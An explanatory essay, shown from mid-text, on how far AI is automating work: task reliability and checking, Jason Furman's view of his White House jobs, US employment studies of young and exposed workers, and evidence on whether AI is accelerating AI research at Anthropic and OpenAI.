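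Whether the errors are independent also matters. If they all come from misreading the brief, they will cluster in the same jobs, and the other jobs will have none. In the extreme case, the machine gets every step of a job right or every step wrong, and 90 per cent of the jobs succeed.

Checking changes the result more than anything else. If a checker catches and repairs four out of five errors before the next step begins, each step is correct 98 per cent of the time and the whole job succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, even though the machine is no better at the steps themselves. People manage long projects the same way. Very few of them could write a contract or build a kitchen without correcting mistakes along the way.

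AI can help check the work, but it still approves much that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety found that models tend to overrate their own work, so it added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This improved the results. The Center also built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25 per cent. A firm that relied on the judge would find nearly two-thirds of the approved work unacceptable. Like the models that did the projects, the judge failed largely because current models lack the skills needed to open a 3D file and inspect its geometry.

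If a person has to check the AI's work, automation may still save her a great deal of time. Suppose a task takes her T hours, and the AI's output is good enough with probability p. She checks the output and does the task herself if it falls short. This saves time on average if checking takes less than p × T hours. For a seven-hour GDPval task, using GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 per cent as p, the limit is about six hours. For a freelance project of the median length, 11.5 hours, using Fable 5's score of 15.8 per cent, it is about 1.8 hours.

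Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index needed only about eleven minutes per project, but they could compare each result with a finished professional version, which a client looking to hire someone would not have. The calculation also assumes that the client spots every bad result, which becomes harder as the AI's mistakes become rarer and less obvious.

### From code to finished software

Software development is a good place to compare gains on tasks with gains in finished products, because programmers have used AI more than most workers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but that releases of finished software had increased by only 30 per cent.

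One would expect this if tasks are complementary and coding is only one of them. Releasing a program also requires deciding what it should do, reviewing and testing the code, and fixing whatever breaks. If coding had taken about 36 per cent of the total time, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else, releases would rise by 30 per cent. If coding became instantaneous, they would rise by only 56 per cent.

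The calculation is a guess about the cause, since coding activity isn't the same as coding speed. Programmers might be producing more code because it now takes less effort, including code nobody needs. The extra activity could also lead to more releases later, once teams have reorganised their reviews and tests or handed them to AI as well. But anyone who measured only the coding would have greatly overestimated the increase in finished software.

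### Jason Furman's two jobs

The economist Jason Furman has held both a junior and a senior job at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the President on the economy. In October 2026 he told a reporter that if he had to choose between twenty staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many of his friends and former colleagues objected. He went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), estimating that about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it from 2013 to 2017.

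As a junior staffer in the 1990s, Furman tracked economic data, wrote short memos and worked on speeches with the Council's chairs, Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen. He thinks AI could now do 95 per cent of that job under the direction of senior people. The remaining 5 per cent was looking after Stiglitz on trips, which once included replacing a tie he had spilled something on. As Chair, Furman spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the President, testifying to Congress and giving speeches, and he thinks AI could not do these things.

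Furman doesn't think the difference comes from talent or seniority. The National Economic Council, another White House office, hires similar young economists, but they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. He considers most of them safer from AI than some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, whose main work is analysing data and emailing the results to somebody else.

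His estimate also shows how people can lose jobs that no machine can fully do. If twenty junior economists each have 5 per cent of their work left, the remaining work adds up to one full-time job, and an employer who can combine it needs one person instead of twenty. Calculations that treat a job as safe until machines can do all its core tasks would miss these losses. They would be more accurate for work that can't be combined. One teacher can't supervise classes in two rooms at the same hour, however much of the lesson planning AI has taken over.

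Furman distinguishes reproducing the Council's past work from working out what it should do in future. For example, a 2016 report on why fewer men were working addressed a question that someone had already identified as important, so an AI system asked to reproduce the report would not have to make that decision. The share of the Council's past output that AI could produce therefore overstates how much of its work AI could take over, because it leaves out most of the work of choosing what to study.

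For Furman, this changes the question from whether AI could replace the staff to whether it should. He said the remaining economists would have to talk constantly to people inside and outside the government, to find new ideas and have their own challenged. An office that kept all 35 people and gave them AI might also investigate questions it never had time for. Whether it would depends on how much more economic advice the President wanted.

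The junior job also trained the people who did it. Furman, who later ran the office, credits that job and the mentoring he received with making him the person he is. If AI wrote the memos, future chairs would have to learn the work somewhere else. The Council has little financial reason to preserve this training, since most of its staff leave for universities or other employers, who get much of the benefit.

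His account is one person's judgement and includes almost no data, as he says. He knows the work unusually well and has tried AI on it, building a tool that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. But nobody has run the Council with ten people. The other 25 people may have done useful things that their Chair never saw, such as noticing that a colleague's figures looked wrong.

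### The gap between 2047 and 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some answered a question about tasks and others a question about occupations. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and of the full automation of labour by 2116.

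Taken literally, the automation of every occupation should not come after the automation of every task. Being a surgeon is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't account for the 69-year gap, because the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. It also told them to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

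The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for several specific ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than someone asked about "tasks", a word that may bring to mind drafting a clause or labelling a picture.

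Another explanation is that the respondents were right to distinguish the two, and didn't take "every task" literally. They may have been thinking of the tasks a job description could list, and believed that a job also requires the judgement to connect them. In that case the later date would be the better guide to when machines could replace workers. The survey can't show which explanation is correct. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no respondent believed that the events would be 69 years apart.

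The later date is also much less stable. In the previous year's survey, the date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 2164, so it moved 48 years closer in one year, while the date for every task moved by 13. A forecast that can shift that much is weak evidence that most people's jobs are safe until the next century.

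## What employment figures show so far

If AI had begun to make most people unemployable, employment and pay would be falling in many occupations at once. People who lost their jobs would not find others that paid a living wage, and workers' share of national income would be shrinking.

Slower hiring in some occupations is a much weaker sign. If a law firm stops hiring junior lawyers and the graduates it would have hired become teachers or compliance officers, AI has displaced them from one occupation, as earlier machines displaced many other people. It would be evidence for the unemployability thesis if those graduates applied for all kinds of jobs for years and nobody offered them enough to live on.

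| Measure | Ordinary displacement | Mass unemployability |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Falls in some occupations, grows in others | Falls in most occupations |
| People who lose their jobs | Most find other work, sometimes at lower pay | Most find nothing that pays a living wage |
| Wages | Fall for some groups | Fall for most workers, including those whose own tasks AI can't do, as displaced people compete with them |
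| Labour share | May fall | Falls steeply |

### The US economy as a whole

US employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and the unemployment rate was 4.1 per cent, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). Professional and business services, which include law firms and consultancies, gained 70,000 jobs, more than any other sector. The Bureau did not attribute any of the changes to AI.

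Other figures are less encouraging. About 2 million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, and 4.8 million were working part-time because they couldn't find full-time work or their employers had cut their hours. Together they made up about 4 per cent of the labour force. An economist quoted in IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026) was concerned that the typical spell of unemployment had lengthened to 11.9 weeks.

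Unemployment can also stay low while hiring is weak. Hindustan Times' *US adds 165,000 jobs in October, unemployment rate dips to 4.1%* (2026) reports that employers added an average of only 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, compared with 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. Because of retirements and lower immigration, about 5,000 new jobs a month are now enough to keep unemployment steady. The newspaper attributes the weak hiring in 2025 to high interest rates and unpredictable trade policy, and part of the economy's growth in 2026 to investment in AI.

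Hourly pay rose in dollars over the year to September 2026 but fell 0.7 per cent after inflation. Falling pay is one of the thesis's predictions, but prices were also rising quickly, partly because a war with Iran had made petrol more expensive.

The labour share fits the thesis best. Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) reports that labour's share of non-farm business output fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and it can fall while workers' pay rises, so this is weak evidence that people are becoming unemployable.

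Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 116,175 such announced cuts in the first eight months of 2026. These were about 22 per cent of all announced cuts, but only about one in 1,400 jobs across the economy. The count may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway, and it leaves out jobs that employers stopped filling.

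### Are exposed occupations losing workers?

Researchers look for AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations according to their exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or assist with. An occupation can be highly exposed even if few people in it have tried AI.

The Budget Lab at Yale University has found no relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment. *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026), a Russian report on its work, covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in some earlier periods, but this began before AI was widely used. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* gives the same overall conclusion.

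NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the Yale researchers and the Brookings Institution also checked whether more of the unemployed were coming from jobs exposed to AI, and found no such pattern. This is good evidence against large numbers of dismissals, but the test could miss graduates who have never had a job, since they have no previous occupation to classify.

Employment has grown faster in occupations more exposed to AI. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compares average employment in 2017–19 with the average in 2023–26. Employment fell by about 3 per cent in the least exposed occupations and rose by about 9 per cent in the most exposed, with nearly all of that growth going to men. Pew does not claim that AI caused these changes, and much of the growth may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

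### The Canaries study

Economy-wide totals can hide losses in a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using ratings of how readily a language model could automate each occupation's tasks. The ratings were made with the help of GPT-4.

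Total employment in the study's sample rose by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, so the study found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed groups would now have 89 and the less exposed groups 110. The study reports a gap of 19 per cent because 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

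Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but did not dismiss them from those jobs more often than from other jobs. Suppose a firm hires 25 people aged 22 every year and they all stay, so it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts its intake to 20 a year, it will have 80 workers in that age group after four years without dismissing anyone. The five people it no longer hires each year may be working elsewhere.

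The best evidence that AI was responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether users hand over a task or get help doing it themselves. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over, with no similar decline where they mostly got help. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, though the occupations may differ in other ways.

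Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they report several reasons for caution, including differences in education. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. If graduates were doing badly for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure would be closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

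The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in the survey's weighting may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms, and those moves could look like job losses in the ADP data.

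### Remote work as a rival explanation

Economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. A manager can't easily supervise or teach a beginner who works from home, so the firm may prefer to hire someone with experience. Many occupations that AI can help with are also easy to do remotely, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

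Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, the junior share of new hires fell more in occupations with greater exposure to either one. By 2025, the difference between occupations one standard deviation above and below average exposure was about 5 percentage points. When they considered both together, the association with remote work remained, but the association with AI became much weaker and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

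The timing also supports their case. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, as the economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, also linked higher unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it.

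Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation by looking at exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young people's employment grew more slowly in these jobs than in less exposed jobs that also required attendance, which suggests that remote work doesn't fully explain the gap. Adjusting for remote work across all occupations reduced the gap only from about 18 to 15 percentage points. The two teams used different data and different definitions of a junior worker, and nobody has fully explained why their results conflict.

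Brynjolfsson and colleagues also stress that the gap kept widening, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. They argue that a temporary pandemic boom in exposed jobs would have stopped affecting the gap once it had unwound, which it had by late 2022. This argument works well against the boom explanation but less well against remote work, which has lasted. In the example of the firm that cut its intake, the number of young workers kept falling for four years after a single change in hiring. If the gap is still widening in 2028, a change that firms made in 2022 will be a much less plausible cause.

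AI and remote work may also have acted together. Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces, which would have made those jobs easier to automate later.

### Where the young workers went

Payroll records can show that an occupation has fewer young workers, but not what happened to the people employers didn't hire. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, comes closer to showing this because it groups graduates by the subject they studied. Orr, Tucker and Warren rated each subject's exposure to AI by the occupations its recent graduates had entered before generative AI spread. A computing graduate therefore counts as highly exposed even if she works in a shop.

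Graduates in the most exposed subjects were initially about 5 percentage points less likely to be employed, and earned about 13 per cent less. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. These losses are serious, but most look like ordinary displacement, since the graduates who moved to other sectors were still working.

Other evidence suggests that something besides AI was hurting young people. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years among young graduates and also among young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* traces the decline in graduates' advantage to the 2010s. Neither finding rules out an additional effect of AI on graduates in particular subjects.

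Even ordinary job loss can do lasting harm. The sociologist Jennie Brand says in UCLA Newsroom's *Job loss and AI-exposed jobs* that people who leave a declining occupation often move to another declining one and end up no better off. For example, an insurance clerk who retrains as a payroll clerk may soon have to change occupations again.

### Earnings and hours among people who use AI

A more direct approach is to compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and teaching, to official records of their pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they reported an early finding that the effects were small.

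Their follow-up, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), uses records up to December 2024. They again found no effect on average earnings or hours, and could rule out one larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The result also held for people who used chatbots every day. One reason may be that people spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, as 85 per cent of users said they did. Some also took on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output.

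Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their hiring of young workers any more than workplaces that didn't. This counts against the simplest AI explanation, in which a firm adopts a chatbot and then needs fewer beginners. AI could still have reduced hiring if firms that used it took customers from firms that didn't. Both might then hire fewer people, and a comparison between them would miss the loss. The records also end before companies made much use of AI agents that complete long tasks by themselves.

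Evidence on US wages is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, found that real wages grew more slowly after 2023 in occupations that used AI heavily, but it found no effect on employment. Only 11 of the study's 321 occupations counted as heavy users, and an economist quoted by Black Enterprise considered the sample too small to be convincing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI.

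The job site Indeed found the opposite of Edlich and Slok in advertised pay. According to Business Today, exposed jobs gained a premium of 5.7 per cent after ChatGPT's release, but this fell to 2.4 per cent when Indeed allowed for seniority. If employers stop advertising junior jobs, the average advertised salary rises even if the pay for each job stays the same.

Acemoglu told CNBC that there is no convincing evidence yet that AI has meaningfully affected wages, according to Black Enterprise. He expects AI to hurt wages more than employment eventually, because the US safety net is weak and people who lose good jobs may have to accept worse ones. Low unemployment alone therefore can't refute the unemployability thesis, but none of these studies shows wages collapsing.

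### How much the figures can rule out

The employment figures are strong evidence that mass displacement has not begun. If most people were becoming unemployable, unemployment would not be 4 per cent, with business services hiring faster than any other sector. The figures can't rule out that AI has already deprived many young people of their first job. The Canaries study makes that plausible, though remote work may explain some or all of the effect.

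Employment figures are much weaker evidence about the future, because AI still does little of the economy's work. In September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. By July 2026 the figure was 22 per cent, though part of the increase comes from a broader survey question. A firm also counts as a user even if it gives AI only a few small tasks. If AI did a tenth of the work at 22 per cent of firms, and those firms were of average size, it would do about 2 per cent of all work. Even if every hour of that work had replaced an hour of paid labour, and no new work had made up for it, the loss would be small enough for other changes in the economy to hide.

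*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, so early figures may overstate the lasting loss. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they collapse, so a healthy labour market at today's level of automation is consistent with the unemployability thesis being either true or false.

Employment among experienced workers would be a better test than hiring of beginners, because firms can stop hiring beginners for many reasons. Pay in the jobs least exposed to AI would also be informative, because it would fall if displaced accountants and programmers crowded into caring, driving and building work.

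## Does automating AI research speed up AI research?

AI still does little of the economy's work, but it already does much of the work at the companies that build it. AI research matters more than any other occupation to the thesis that automation leads to beyond-human capability, because its product is the next AI system. An AI that drafts contracts makes them cheaper for a law firm without itself improving, while one that does AI research may produce a successor that is better at every task, including AI research.

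The share of research work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up research, and both are different from how fast new models become more capable. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 writing code, 30 waiting for experiments to run, and 30 choosing ideas and interpreting results. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project still takes 60 days, so research goes only 1.67 times as fast. Progress in capability may speed up by less than this, because researchers duplicate one another's work and good ideas become harder to find. If the return to effort is 0.6, as in one version of the feedback formula, 1.67 times as much research effort produces only 1.36 times as much progress.

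### What the laboratories report

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says staff used chatbots for short snippets of code until 2025, when they began using agents that could write and edit entire files. People still review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that their reviews have become the main constraint. The 80 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast research is moving.

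Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is closer to a measure of research, but people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and models can rate work too generously. For instance, the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

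OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in its research organisation worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

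These figures count effort whether or not it produces a useful result, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also reports that the agents' success rate rose between January and July, but it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

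### How much faster researchers work

Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 30 per cent increase a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff knew about earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

That research included an experiment in early 2025, in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, some of the original developers were 18 per cent faster with AI and newly recruited developers were 4 per cent faster, but both results were consistent with no effect. The true gain may have been much larger, because the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may have benefited more.

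Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code written. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculates that if each line was as useful as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. If agents use three lines where a person would have used one, for example, much of the increase in code doesn't reflect more work done.

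In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given whole research projects based on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show how a company could automate most of the coding in a project and get no usable research from it.

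METR tested agents on a narrower problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each further gain of one per cent took people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The starting point was already highly optimised, so the models might have done better on a program that people had worked on less.

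*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest is very quick at first and then slows. An agent's first few weeks on a problem could therefore mislead us about how much it would speed up research over several years.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence about the rate of capability gain appeared in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

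METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, it guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. The pace had increased by 0.9 times the earlier rate, so if that guess is right, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

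This calculation helps reconcile the finding with a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, that Anthropic published in September. The card reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A 1.5-fold speed-up from AI would be substantial but less than twofold.

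The size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when its progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's central estimate of the speedup is 1.9, and its confidence interval includes values above and below two.

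Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends the redactions by saying that details of what caused the speed-up could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

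The estimate also depends on unreleased models and on when the acceleration is assumed to have begun. Anthropic's figures from the spring implied an acceleration of 1.86 times if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. METR's later estimate uses more models, so it is less sensitive to any one of them, but a year is still a short period from which to infer a lasting trend.

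### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If AI makes research 1.9 times as fast and has no further effect, progress will continue at the new pace. An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

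Their model follows a loop with three links. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output that results from a one per cent change in its input. The acceleration sustains itself if

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (capability gained from efficiency) × (research effort gained from capability) > 1

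Cunningham and colleagues assume that each 1 per cent increase in research effort makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. Judging by past models, a model seems to gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithms become about 15 per cent more efficient. Each point must therefore add about 15 per cent to research effort to produce the next one.

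To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity in early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop is a little more than half as strong as it needs to be.

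The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The efficiency figure may be too low, because they also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. The table shows how much stronger the loop would have to become under different assumptions if research inputs still tripled each year.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Increase needed if efficiency triples each year | Increase needed if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
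|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times | None |

The loop is therefore too weak in most of these cases, but not all. The calculation also treats a gain in productivity as an equal gain in research effort. This probably overstates AI's effect, since research needs experiments as well as labour.

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If efficiency triples each year, the 7.3-fold increase needed in the top row of the table falls within his range. Much of his disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues could therefore be about how much AI helps researchers now. Naam also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research,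 that accelerating progress would require exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign of an acceleration yet. METR's findings count against the last argument, though Naam did not have the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models when he made it.

The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the new model were less than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, that doubling would pass the threshold. But METR collected these estimates through informal polls and interviews, and METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic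 for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

Some of the recent acceleration may come from a rapid shift of research compute to coding agents, which can't continue at this pace for long. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Once that share exceeds 1 per cent, it can't grow a hundredfold again. For this reason, *From Grind to Grasp* uses a stricter test of self-improvement, which requires each system in a sequence to help produce a successor that can make further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources. A company could speed up its research by running many more agents without passing this test.

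Money could also keep progress accelerating when the software loop can't. If better models bring in more revenue, a company can buy more chips and data to build even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower. It would also need customers or investors to keep paying, whereas a self-sustaining software loop could run on the chips a company already has.

### Computing power, time and judgement

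AI laboratories use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If agents proposed ten times as many ideas but the company had no more chips, most ideas would have to wait, or each would get a much smaller test.

Researchers at OpenAI seem to have more uses for chips than their supply allows. In August, new security rules forced them to cut the computing power they used for experiments with GPT-6 Astra by 59 per cent in a week. They quickly shifted computing power to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. This doesn't show how much having fewer chips would slow research, and existing studies are inconclusive about how well extra labour can replace experiments.

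Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest training runs, at about 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, at 1.5 times. In an extreme case they use as an illustration, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also increases. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs simply because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they could look for improvements that work at the existing scale.

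The time it takes to train models also limits how much automation can speed up AI research. Suppose a laboratory spends nine months on research and three months training each new model. Even if AI made the research instantaneous, the cycle would only shrink from twelve months to three, so new models would arrive only four times as often. Ord calls this delay the generation time. A laboratory could shorten it by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but those improvements might be smaller.

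Agents may also lack research judgement, the ability to tell which ideas deserve an expensive test, but the evidence conflicts. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Yet the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could not produce results that satisfied the original authors. It may be much easier to choose well at a decision point that somebody has already identified than to find the decision points in one's own project. Jason Furman drew a similar distinction between reproducing a report and deciding what to report on.

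The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects agents to overcome this weakness as they did in mathematics. He thinks AI research is largely a matter of persistently finding many easy improvements, which suits agents because they don't tire. The comparison with mathematics works well for tasks such as making a program run faster, because a computer can measure the result at once. It is weaker for a new way of training large models, where the equivalent of checking a proof might be a training run that takes weeks and costs millions of dollars.

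METR did not see evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. That finding deserves to be taken seriously because METR's investigators saw data that outside critics have not, but Anthropic redacted the investigators' analysis of specific bottlenecks. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. AI has therefore sped up research while people still do some of its most important parts, and the published evidence does not show how close AI is to doing them.

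Some insiders expect AI to automate AI research soon. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others reported tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki was worried enough to call separately for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. These forecasts come from people who know the work well, but the extrapolations assume that longer projects mainly require more of what agents already do.

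### From code and mathematics to other abilities

If AI research did accelerate, the new models might still improve mostly at the things AI researchers do. In June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic had shown only that people could write code faster with AI. He thinks AGI will need new ideas as well as better-optimised code. METR's later findings weaken his argument about Anthropic's evidence, because they concern the scores of finished models. They don't settle whether AGI needs new ideas, since a model can score much higher on existing tests without anyone discovering a new way for models to learn.

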